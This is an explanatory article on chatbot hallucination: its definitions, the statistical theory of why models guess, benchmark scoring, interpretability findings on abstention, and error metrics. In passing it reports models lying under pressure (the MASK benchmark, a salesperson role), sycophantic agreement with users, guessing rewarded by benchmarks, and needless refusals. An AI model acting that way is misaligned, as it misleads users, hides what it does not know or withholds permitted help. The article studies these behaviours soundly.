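# Reducing hallucinations in deployed chatbots and choosing models tuned for factuality

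## What counts as a hallucination

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn the patterns of language from very large collections of text and then generate their own. They answer most ordinary questions correctly, but occasionally give a wrong date of birth or cite a court case that never took place, just as fluently and confidently. These errors are usually called hallucinations, plausible but false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai. It gave three different titles, all wrong.

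The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means perceiving something that is not there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) justifies borrowing it on the grounds that in both cases the unreal thing is hard to tell from the real one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that critics object to the term because a language model is indifferent to truth and so does not misperceive anything. That seems fair, but the word is not going away. The more practical problem for a buyer is that researchers count quite different things as hallucinations, so a vendor's announcement that a new model hallucinates 40% less means little unless the buyer knows what the vendor counted.

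### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software hands the model a prompt, meaning the user's question together with any instructions and documents that go with it, and the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, write the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x as a product:

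P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each factor is the chance of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The product does not measure whether y is true. If a false answer is the more likely continuation, the model will tend to produce it.

The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. OpenAI points out that nobody has labelled the statements in that text true or false. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to shape how the model answers, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. It turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions, and it largely determines whether the model will say "I don't know". The model's stored knowledge stops at a cut-off date unless the developer trains it further.

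Many current models can also reason in writing before they answer, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much they do so. The same model may get a question wrong at low effort and right at high effort, or the reverse, so a test result applies only to the setting used in the test. OpenAI said that GPT-5, its main model in 2025, hallucinated less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning".

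In a consumer app, the vendor gives the model instructions and often a web search, whose results go into the prompt. A business usually reaches the same model through a programming interface (an API), where the model receives only what the business's software sends, unless a developer switches search on. If a user asks about a fare rule that changed last week, the app may find the new rule while the model without search repeats the old one or makes one up. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) put the dissertation question to three popular models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they noted that none of the models had searched the web. Good experiences with an app are therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave in a company's own product.

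### False, or merely unsupported

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", so identifying one means checking the statement against the facts. In an older line of research, the test is only whether the source text supports the statement. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examines programs that summarise news articles and classes any part of a summary "not supported by the input document" as hallucinated, even if it is true. One article in the paper's data described Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. The journalist's own summary added "2016", which counts as a hallucination under this definition even though it was correct.

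Maynez and colleagues used the term "factual hallucinations" for correct information that a summary adds to its source article, and they were willing to accept it where it made a better summary. Annotators judged 2,500 one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, with some of the summaries written by journalists and most by machines. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the material from outside the article was wrong. Those systems were far weaker than today's, so the percentages are out of date, but the distinction between factuality and faithfulness is still in use. A model's statements are factual if they agree with the world, and faithful if they agree with the documents the model received, whether or not those documents are right.

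A factually correct answer can still be unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. *HalluLens* counts this as a hallucination because it defines the term as inconsistency with the input or the training data, and treats factuality as a separate matter.

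Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this rival definition and note that their mathematical results also cover it, because they assume error-free training data, which cannot support a false statement. That assumption doesn't hold in practice. Company documents go out of date, for example, and a model can then be faithful to them and still be wrong.

"Support" also needs careful definition. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, Kees van Deemter (2024) examined existing classifications of hallucination in data-to-text systems and proposed a synthesis based on logic. The paper also covers omission, which is useful because counting only the statements that do not follow from the source misses any source information the answer leaves out.

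Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to resolve the dispute by arguing that every definition depends on three choices, usually unstated: what serves as the reference for truth, how much of that reference the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In their example, a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is a hallucination if the reference is the passage, but correct if the reference is the real world. This shows that anyone defining hallucination has to choose a reference, though it doesn't settle which one.

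Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, add confidence as a further condition, so that only a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt is a hallucination. They count "I'm not sure, but maybe …" as an expression of uncertainty, because it warns the reader. They also count abstention as an expression of uncertainty. Abstention means declining to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person. In their review of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title at five leading conferences, 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination apart from uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

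The choice of definition can change the results considerably. Kim and colleagues gave factual questions to two small open models and sorted the ones the models got wrong. When they added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", the share they classed as expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Scoring every response as right or wrong would have missed most of that change.

### Errors that look like hallucination

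A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants the listener to accept, whereas a hallucination requires no such belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated the two by asking models about a fact neutrally, to establish what they "believed", and then in a situation that gave them a reason to say otherwise. A clear contradiction counted as a lie. Most of the 30 models they tested lied in more than a third of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), which suggests that being better informed does not make a model more honest. A business can also cause lying through the role it assigns a model. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes inducing lies just by casting the model as a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost.

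Agreeing with a user's mistake, which researchers call sycophancy, is more closely related to hallucination. Suppose a passenger writes "I believe I have 60 days to claim", and the chatbot agrees, although the limit is 30. The reply is false, so any count of false statements should include it. But the same chatbot may well give the right limit to a passenger who asks what it is, so a tester who uses only neutral questions will miss the problem.

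Definitions of hallucination differ on how to treat outdated knowledge. Bang and colleagues describe a model with a September 2023 training cut-off that is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is wrong, but it matches everything the model learned, so they do not count it as a hallucination. A definition based only on truth would classify it as one.

Researchers also disagree about whether faulty reasoning counts as hallucination. Anh-Hoang and colleagues list "logical hallucination" as a separate type, and Kalai and colleagues include a model's miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Liu and colleagues reserve the term for a wrong picture of the world, excluding both bad planning and cases in which training has taught a model to sound sure when it is not. The latter exclusion fits poorly with their formal definition, which covers any output containing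 a false claim, because overconfident outputs usually contain one. For a company, it seems best to count a miscalculated refund as a false statement and record the cause separately, because the fix is a calculator rather than better documents.

### Six replies from an airline's chatbot

Suppose an airline gives its support chatbot a folder of policy pages. Cancelling a flexible ticket now costs €40, but the folder still lists last year's fee of €25. The table applies three tests for hallucination to six replies. A statement is a hallucination under OpenAI's test if it is false, under Maynez and colleagues' test if the folder does not support it, and under Kim and colleagues' test if it is wrong and shows no sign of doubt.

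| Reply | The facts | False | Unsupported | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can return any ticket within 14 days for a full refund." | No such rule exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Cancelling a flexible ticket costs €25." | An exact quotation from the old page | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Lisbon keeps the same time as London." | True, but not in the folder | No | Yes | No |
| "I'm not sure, but I think cabin bags can weigh 12 kg." | The limit is 8 kg; the folder is silent | Yes | Yes | No |
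| "Children under two can sit on an adult's lap (Conditions, section 7.4)." | The rule is real and in the folder; section 7.4 does not exist | Only the citation | Only the citation | Only if the grader checks the citation |
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | The folder has the answer, and the chatbot gives it when a customer words the question differently | No | No | No |

Nobody disputes that the 14-day refund counts as a hallucination. It is also the expensive error, because a customer may act on it and hold the airline to it, as happened to Air Canada.

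The €25 fee does the customer the same kind of harm, even though the chatbot read its page correctly. The reply would get full marks on a test of faithfulness to the folder, and a more truthful model would quote the same page. The airline has to correct the folder, but it will discover the error only if its answer key contains the current fee.

The remark about Lisbon is harmless and probably welcome. An insurer or a hospital might still forbid such replies because staff cannot check them against an approved text. It would then want the strict test of support. An airline that allows such replies needs another way to check that they are true.

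Whether the 12 kg guess counts as an error depends on the scoring rule. OpenAI counts a response as an abstention only if it contains no specific answer, so it would score the guess as an error. Kim and colleagues would classify it as uncertainty. A chatbot that hedges often could therefore score much better on one test than on another. The hedge does warn the passenger that the answer may be wrong, but the warning may not help them at the gate.

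A grader who checks only the rule will miss the invented section number and pass the reply. Liu and colleagues split an answer into separate claims and fail it if any claim is false. That is the right approach here, because a careful customer or employee would use the citation to check the rest of the reply.

No definition of hallucination covers needless refusals, which are omissions in van Deemter's terms. Each one leaves the airline with a phone call to handle. A chatbot that refused every question would never hallucinate, so a deployer (the business that puts the chatbot in front of customers or staff) has to count refusals as well.

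Even a complete count of hallucinations treats all errors alike. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) argues that severity matters more than number. In a medical summary, wrongly reporting that the patient vomited is a serious error, but wrongly reporting that the patient's wife vomited probably is not. A system with more hallucinations can therefore be better if fewer of them are serious. Reiter would also count true but misleading statements as hallucinations, such as telling a customer who asks about their own basic ticket that "flexible tickets are refundable".

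Liu and colleagues advise developers to decide what counts as the reference in their own system. For this airline, a sensible choice would be the policy now in force. The folder would override the model's memory, and a person would take the questions that the folder does not cover.

### Calibration

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but I think 12 kg" is useful only if the chatbot is wrong more often when it hedges. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, 80% of the answers a well-calibrated chatbot gives with 80% confidence should be right.

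Calibration is different from knowing a lot. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Calibration also doesn't require a large model. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a small model with no ability in the language can simply report that, while a model with some ability must estimate how reliable its answer is.

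## Why language models invent facts, and whether they must

Pretraining teaches a model to produce text that resembles its training data, and most tests that developers run afterwards reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace hallucination to these two pressures in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), a revision of a September 2025 preprint. They prove that pretraining would lead to false statements even if the training data contained none, though they accept that models also repeat falsehoods from that data.

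### Generating and judging

The proof compares generating a text with a task that looks easier, which is judging whether a given text is valid. It has four steps:

1. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can double as a judge. It accepts a text if the probability is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise.
2. If the judge makes mistakes, the model also generates errors, at a rate of at least roughly twice the judge's, provided that the model is calibrated.
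3. Pretraining makes a model approximately calibrated.
4. For some facts, such as the birthday of someone the training data never mention, no judge can do better than chance. A pretrained model will therefore generate errors about them.

Theorem 1 makes the second step exact. It assumes a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error, and training data that contain only valid ones. The judge sits an exam in which half the texts come from the training distribution and half are errors picked evenly at random. It accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

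err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the exam that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for facts such as dates, where there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training data.

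This follows from considering the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. One kind is accepting an error whose probability is above the threshold. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The judge also wrongly rejects valid texts below the threshold. Suppose these make up a share b of the training data, and so b/2 of the exam. The model must generate below-threshold texts with a probability within δ of b. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are only |V| of them and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − |V|/|E| − δ, are errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

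Ignoring abstention, a question about a stranger's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the exam wrong. Since δ is zero here, the theorem says the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a judge can learn, and pretrained models seldom misspell words.

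The third step depends on pretraining, which minimises cross-entropy loss. This loss is high when the model gives a low probability to text that actually occurs. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the above-threshold texts up or down would reduce the loss. A well-trained model should gain little from such a simple change, so its δ should be small.

### Facts that appear once

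Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, to estimate how many facts are like the stranger's birthday. The idea comes from Alan Turing's estimate of "missing mass", the probability that the next observation will be something new. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%.

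Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of new birthday statements from the same kinds of text would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated pretrained model produces dates for such people about as often as the texts do and is right once in 365 times, so it gets about 20% of birthdays wrong. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the data does not solve the problem, because the model still copies the texts' mix of dates and abstentions.

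The full bound for birthdays, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

sr is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. The correction for N lowers the guaranteed error rate more than the 20% example suggests. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. A matching upper bound shows that some calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate.

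The result extends an earlier one from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which covered neither prompts nor abstention. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training data is large enough relative to the number of facts missing from it, unless one adds an assumption about how regular those facts are. Kalai and colleagues cite an experimental study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

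The bound also assumes that facts follow no pattern and that users ask about each fact as often as the training texts mention it. But an airline's customers ask about its current rules, which may not be in the training data, so a singleton rate for the web would be a poor guide to how often the airline's chatbot is wrong.

### Why models invent references

This theory has trouble explaining invented references to books and articles, which have been among the most prominent hallucinations. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so most references should appear in the training data more than once. Kalai and Vempala therefore concluded that there was no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about references.

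Kalai and colleagues reply that the singleton bound is only a minimum, so the error rate can be high even when the bound is low. They suggest that the high rate comes from poor model fit, meaning that the type of model cannot represent the facts well or that training has not found a good version of it. Their theorem covers this too, because a type of model that is poor at judging whether statements are correct must also be poor at generating correct ones.

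Trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, for example, predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model could not reliably continue "She lost it and was completely out of …" with "her" and "He lost it and was completely out of …" with "his", because both prompts end in "out of". It had to get at least half of such endings wrong, however much text it learned from.

Letter counting is a modern case. The preprint from OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials. The model receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one D.

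Poor fit is a plausible but unproven cause of invented references. Kalai and colleagues are right that a database of titles would be more reliable than a neural network, but they do not measure how reliable a network could be. Research on the internal workings of models, discussed below, offers another explanation.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when asked for a birthday it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks, the sets of questions developers use to compare models, discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A guess with a 5% chance, for example, earns 0.05 points on average.

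To see how common this scoring is, they examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining, including the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro and the software-repair test SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users out of ten. The grader is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" can still score lower than an invented answer.

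The sample is only ten benchmarks, but they are the ones relevant to the argument because developers publish their scores on many of them when they release a model.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show what accuracy can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
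| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini was therefore less accurate in the first test because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

Better models will still have this problem, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores at least as well as declining to answer when the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalise errors and state the penalty in the question.

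The argument is weaker in linking scoring to behaviour. OpenAI concedes in its summary of the research that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They influence which models and methods developers choose. In the *Nature* paper's experiment, making four leading models withhold inconsistent answers reduced both their errors and their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. The paper does not show that any developer has made such a choice, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy. The pressure to guess seems real, but this evidence does not show how strong it is.

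### What post-training can change

OpenAI's preprint states that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", which have had only pretraining. Some readers nevertheless apply the pretraining bound to finished chatbots. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026), for example, cites it as evidence of "irreducible error floors" that post-training cannot remove.

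The disagreement is about δ. Theorem 1 holds for any model, but only pretraining gives a reason to expect a small δ. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, and it satisfies the theorem because its δ is close to 1. Post-training can move a model partway toward this behavior.

Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", where calibration means how closely a model's output matches its training text. A chatbot can produce birthdays less often than web pages do and still be right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Post-training can also damage this match between confidence and accuracy. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its results well before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers, but less well afterwards.

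Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of what post-training changes in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Without using the usual chat format, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked the same model in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it replied with an apology and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

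Models with similar knowledge can also differ greatly in how much they invent. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each correctly described 38.8% of the people and things they were asked about. But Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its responses and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often. The comparison shows that gaps in knowledge need not lead to false statements, but it does not isolate the effect of post-training, because the two models also differ in pretraining.

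A model that learns to abstain can say "I don't know" instead of inventing a fact, such as someone's birthday, but it needs new information to give the right answer.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much broader claim that no language model of any design can avoid hallucination. They treat a model as a computable function that turns questions into answers, and the truth as another function that gives each question exactly one correct answer. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

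Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They construct a table with a row for every model at every stage of training and a column for every possible question. They then define the correct answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's, and so on. Every model in the table is therefore wrong at least once. A variation on the argument makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

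The proof is valid, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. Xu and colleagues construct f to defeat the models, and the proof doesn't imply that birthdays or baggage rules behave like f. They also name some real tasks that exceed current models' computing limits. One, which customers rarely ask for, is listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet, where the work doubles with each extra character.

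Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that even infinitely many wrong answers can be rare in practice if people almost never ask the questions that produce them. Xu and colleagues also accept that their theorem does not apply to models that draw on outside knowledge such as a database, so it does not cover many business chatbots.

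The most important objection is that a model can abstain. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the ground-truth function f gives some other answer, which is not how most people use the word. They respond that once a model answers any question outside its training data, some possible f makes the answer wrong. That is true, but the same is true of a person who draws any conclusion beyond what they have observed.

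OpenAI's preprint counters the claim that language models must hallucinate with the example of a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator. The program could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor chatbot. The preprint cites theoretical work on this trade-off, which shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

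The program also abstains automatically when a question is missing from the database, because the lookup fails. A language model has no equivalent trigger, since it can always produce a next token. To abstain at the right moments, it needs an internal signal that separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

### Known and unknown names inside the model

There is good evidence that such signals exist. Lindsey and colleagues looked for them in Claude 3.5 Haiku by building an approximate copy of the model from about 30 million "features". These are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced how the features influenced one another, then checked the result by turning some features up or down in the original model.

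Researchers found that one chatbot has a group of "can't answer" features that seems to be active by default whenever a user asks it something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for known people and topics suppress it. So the chatbot answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers turned up the "known" features during the Batkin question, the chatbot named a seemingly random sport. When they turned those features down during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave uncertain replies.

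This mechanism could also explain some invented references. Asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name even though it could not recall his papers. Suppressing these features enough made the model decline to answer. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous co-author of the study, it declined without any intervention. If this pattern is general, a tester who asks only about made-up names will miss the errors that occur when a model recognises a name but cannot recall the facts.

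Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about how much they have explained. Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Che and Li's *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) shows that this caution was justified. It re-examined features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that distinguish known from unknown films, songs, cities and basketball players. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had reported these features in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025). The new study confirmed that forcing the "unknown" feature to extreme values raised abstention on 400 questions from 33% to 79%. But setting it to a high value within its natural range raised abstention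 by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The same kind of test on a feature for refusing instructions produced a rise of 29 points, so the method can detect an effect.

Che and Li also compared questions that used a common name with questions that used a rare one for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the model's whole internal state at that point from the common-name question to the rare-name one reproduced almost all of the gain, while copying only the "known" feature reproduced none. The model evidently has useful information about whether it recognises something, but these single features contain little of it. Che and Li did not test Claude, so their results weaken the simple switch explanation but do not disprove Lindsey and colleagues' account.

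In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked why models answer even when the warning signal is present. They studied ten open models from five families, using questions that have no definite answer or lack the information needed to answer them. Just before each reply, they compared the model's score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of an abstention. The difference predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. It also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

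They traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model's total. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining tend to act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. After the abstaining components were strengthened, the models leaned towards answering about 20% of unanswerable questions, down from about 30%. But they also leaned towards declining about 42% of answerable questions, up from 32%.

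That trade-off can be improved. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program to read the same components and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81% of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than decisions based on the models' own scores, and cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. The models therefore contained better information about when to abstain than they were using. The experiments did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about Karpathy's papers.

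## Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

The same model can have several correct hallucination rates, because testers count different things and divide by different totals. In one OpenAI test, dividing a model's wrong answers by all the questions gives a rate of 40%, while dividing them by the questions it did not answer correctly gives 89%.

### Measures for short answers

Tests such as SimpleQA sort each response as correct, wrong or an abstention. Some add a group for partially correct answers, such as "25" where the exact figure is 24.8. Let c, i, a and p be the numbers of correct, wrong, abstaining and partially correct responses, and N their total. The main measures are:

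- Accuracy = c / N
- Wrong answers over all questions = i / N
- Wrong answers over attempts = i / (c + p + i)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a), which is wrong answers over all responses that were not correct
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

This meaning of "hallucination rate" comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Other publications use the phrase for other fractions, so a reported rate is hard to interpret unless you know its denominator.

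In 2025, OpenAI published SimpleQA results for the two small models that Kalai and colleagues later tested. GPT-5-mini, listed there as gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Its predecessor, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The other figures in this table are calculated from those percentages.

| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Better model |
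|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% | o4-mini |
| Wrong over all questions | 26% | 75% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Wrong over attempts | 54% | 76% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Net score | −4 | −51 | gpt-5-thinking-mini |

o4-mini ranks first only on accuracy, where it leads by two points. A change of set-up can move accuracy by more than that. In Kalai and colleagues' run, accuracy was about six points lower for the newer model and three points lower for the older one. The gap in wrong answers is far too large for a change of set-up to explain.

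The share of all questions a model answers wrongly is the most useful figure for predicting how many false answers customers will receive, but a model can improve it just by declining to answer more often. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the company's pre-release tests, reports that the smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, answered 31% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, compared with 40% for the full-size gpt-5-thinking. But the small model got only 11% right, against 55% for the large one. The net score is −20 for the small model and +15 for the large one.

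Hallucination rate measures what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer. It does not measure how often that happens. The two are linked by a simple identity:

wrong over all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

A very knowledgeable model can therefore have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the top net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly and has a hallucination rate of about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on the same page, 8%, so hallucination rate alone is a poor basis for choosing between the two.

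OpenAI and Artificial Analysis define "hallucination rate" differently. OpenAI's SimpleQA table divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives gpt-5-thinking a rate of 40%. The model abstained on only 5% of the questions, so its rate is 40/45, or 89%, by Artificial Analysis's formula, which divides wrong answers by wrong answers plus abstentions. OpenAI's 40% is therefore not directly comparable with a 57% from AA-Omniscience, which also uses different questions.

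### Claims and whole responses

Most chatbot answers contain more than one fact, so a single mark of right or wrong loses a lot of information. Testers handle this by splitting a response into claims, meaning individual factual statements, and checking each one. They can then report two rates:

- Claim-level error rate = false claims / all claims
- Response-level error rate = responses with at least one major false claim / all responses

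A low error rate per claim can mean a much higher error rate per response, because each additional claim could be false. If each claim independently has a probability q of being false, a response with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1%, that probability is about 10% for ten claims and 39% for fifty.

Errors in real answers are correlated. A model that mistakes one company for another will get a whole paragraph wrong. If every response has n claims and a fraction q of all claims are wrong, the share of responses containing an error can be anywhere from q, when every claim in the affected responses is wrong, to nq, when no response contains two errors. A deployer cannot tell from the claim-level rate alone where in that range a chatbot falls.

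For its GPT-5 card, OpenAI measured both rates on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers, looked for errors with the help of web access. The chart OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results, including the number of correct claims in an average response:

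| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two rates for gpt-5-thinking look surprisingly close, but only the first column includes minor errors. The model made about 7.5 claims per response. If its errors were independent, a 4.5% error rate per claim would have put at least one mistake, major or minor, in about 29% of responses. Most of its mistakes must have been minor, clustered in the same responses, or both.

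The last column matters because a model can lower both error rates by saying less. A chatbot that makes one safe claim per reply will score very well on both. The gpt-5-main model gave 13% fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o, so some of its improvement at the response level may come from shorter answers. Shorter answers don't explain the improvement in gpt-5-thinking, which gave only 6% fewer correct claims per response than o3 but had a 65% lower error rate per claim.

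A model's claims can also become more accurate while its responses contain errors almost as often. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, which OpenAI attributed to the new model making more claims per response. If a model halves its error rate per claim from 2% to 1% but makes twenty claims instead of ten, about 18% of its responses will contain a mistake either way, assuming errors are independent. Readers get twice as many claims at the same risk of error, which helps someone researching a market but not someone who only wanted to know a baggage limit. OpenAI's test used conversations in which users had flagged a hallucination, and thezvi points out that this should slightly favour any new model, since the prompts are known failures of existing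 ones.

OpenAI's December 2025 reports on GPT-5.2 show how much the choice of figure affects how large an improvement seems. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) announced that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. That reflects a fall from 8.8% to 6.1% with search, or 2.7 percentage points. Without search, the rate fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%, so a business that uses the model without search misses most of the improvement. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, described the new model as on a par with its predecessors or slightly better.

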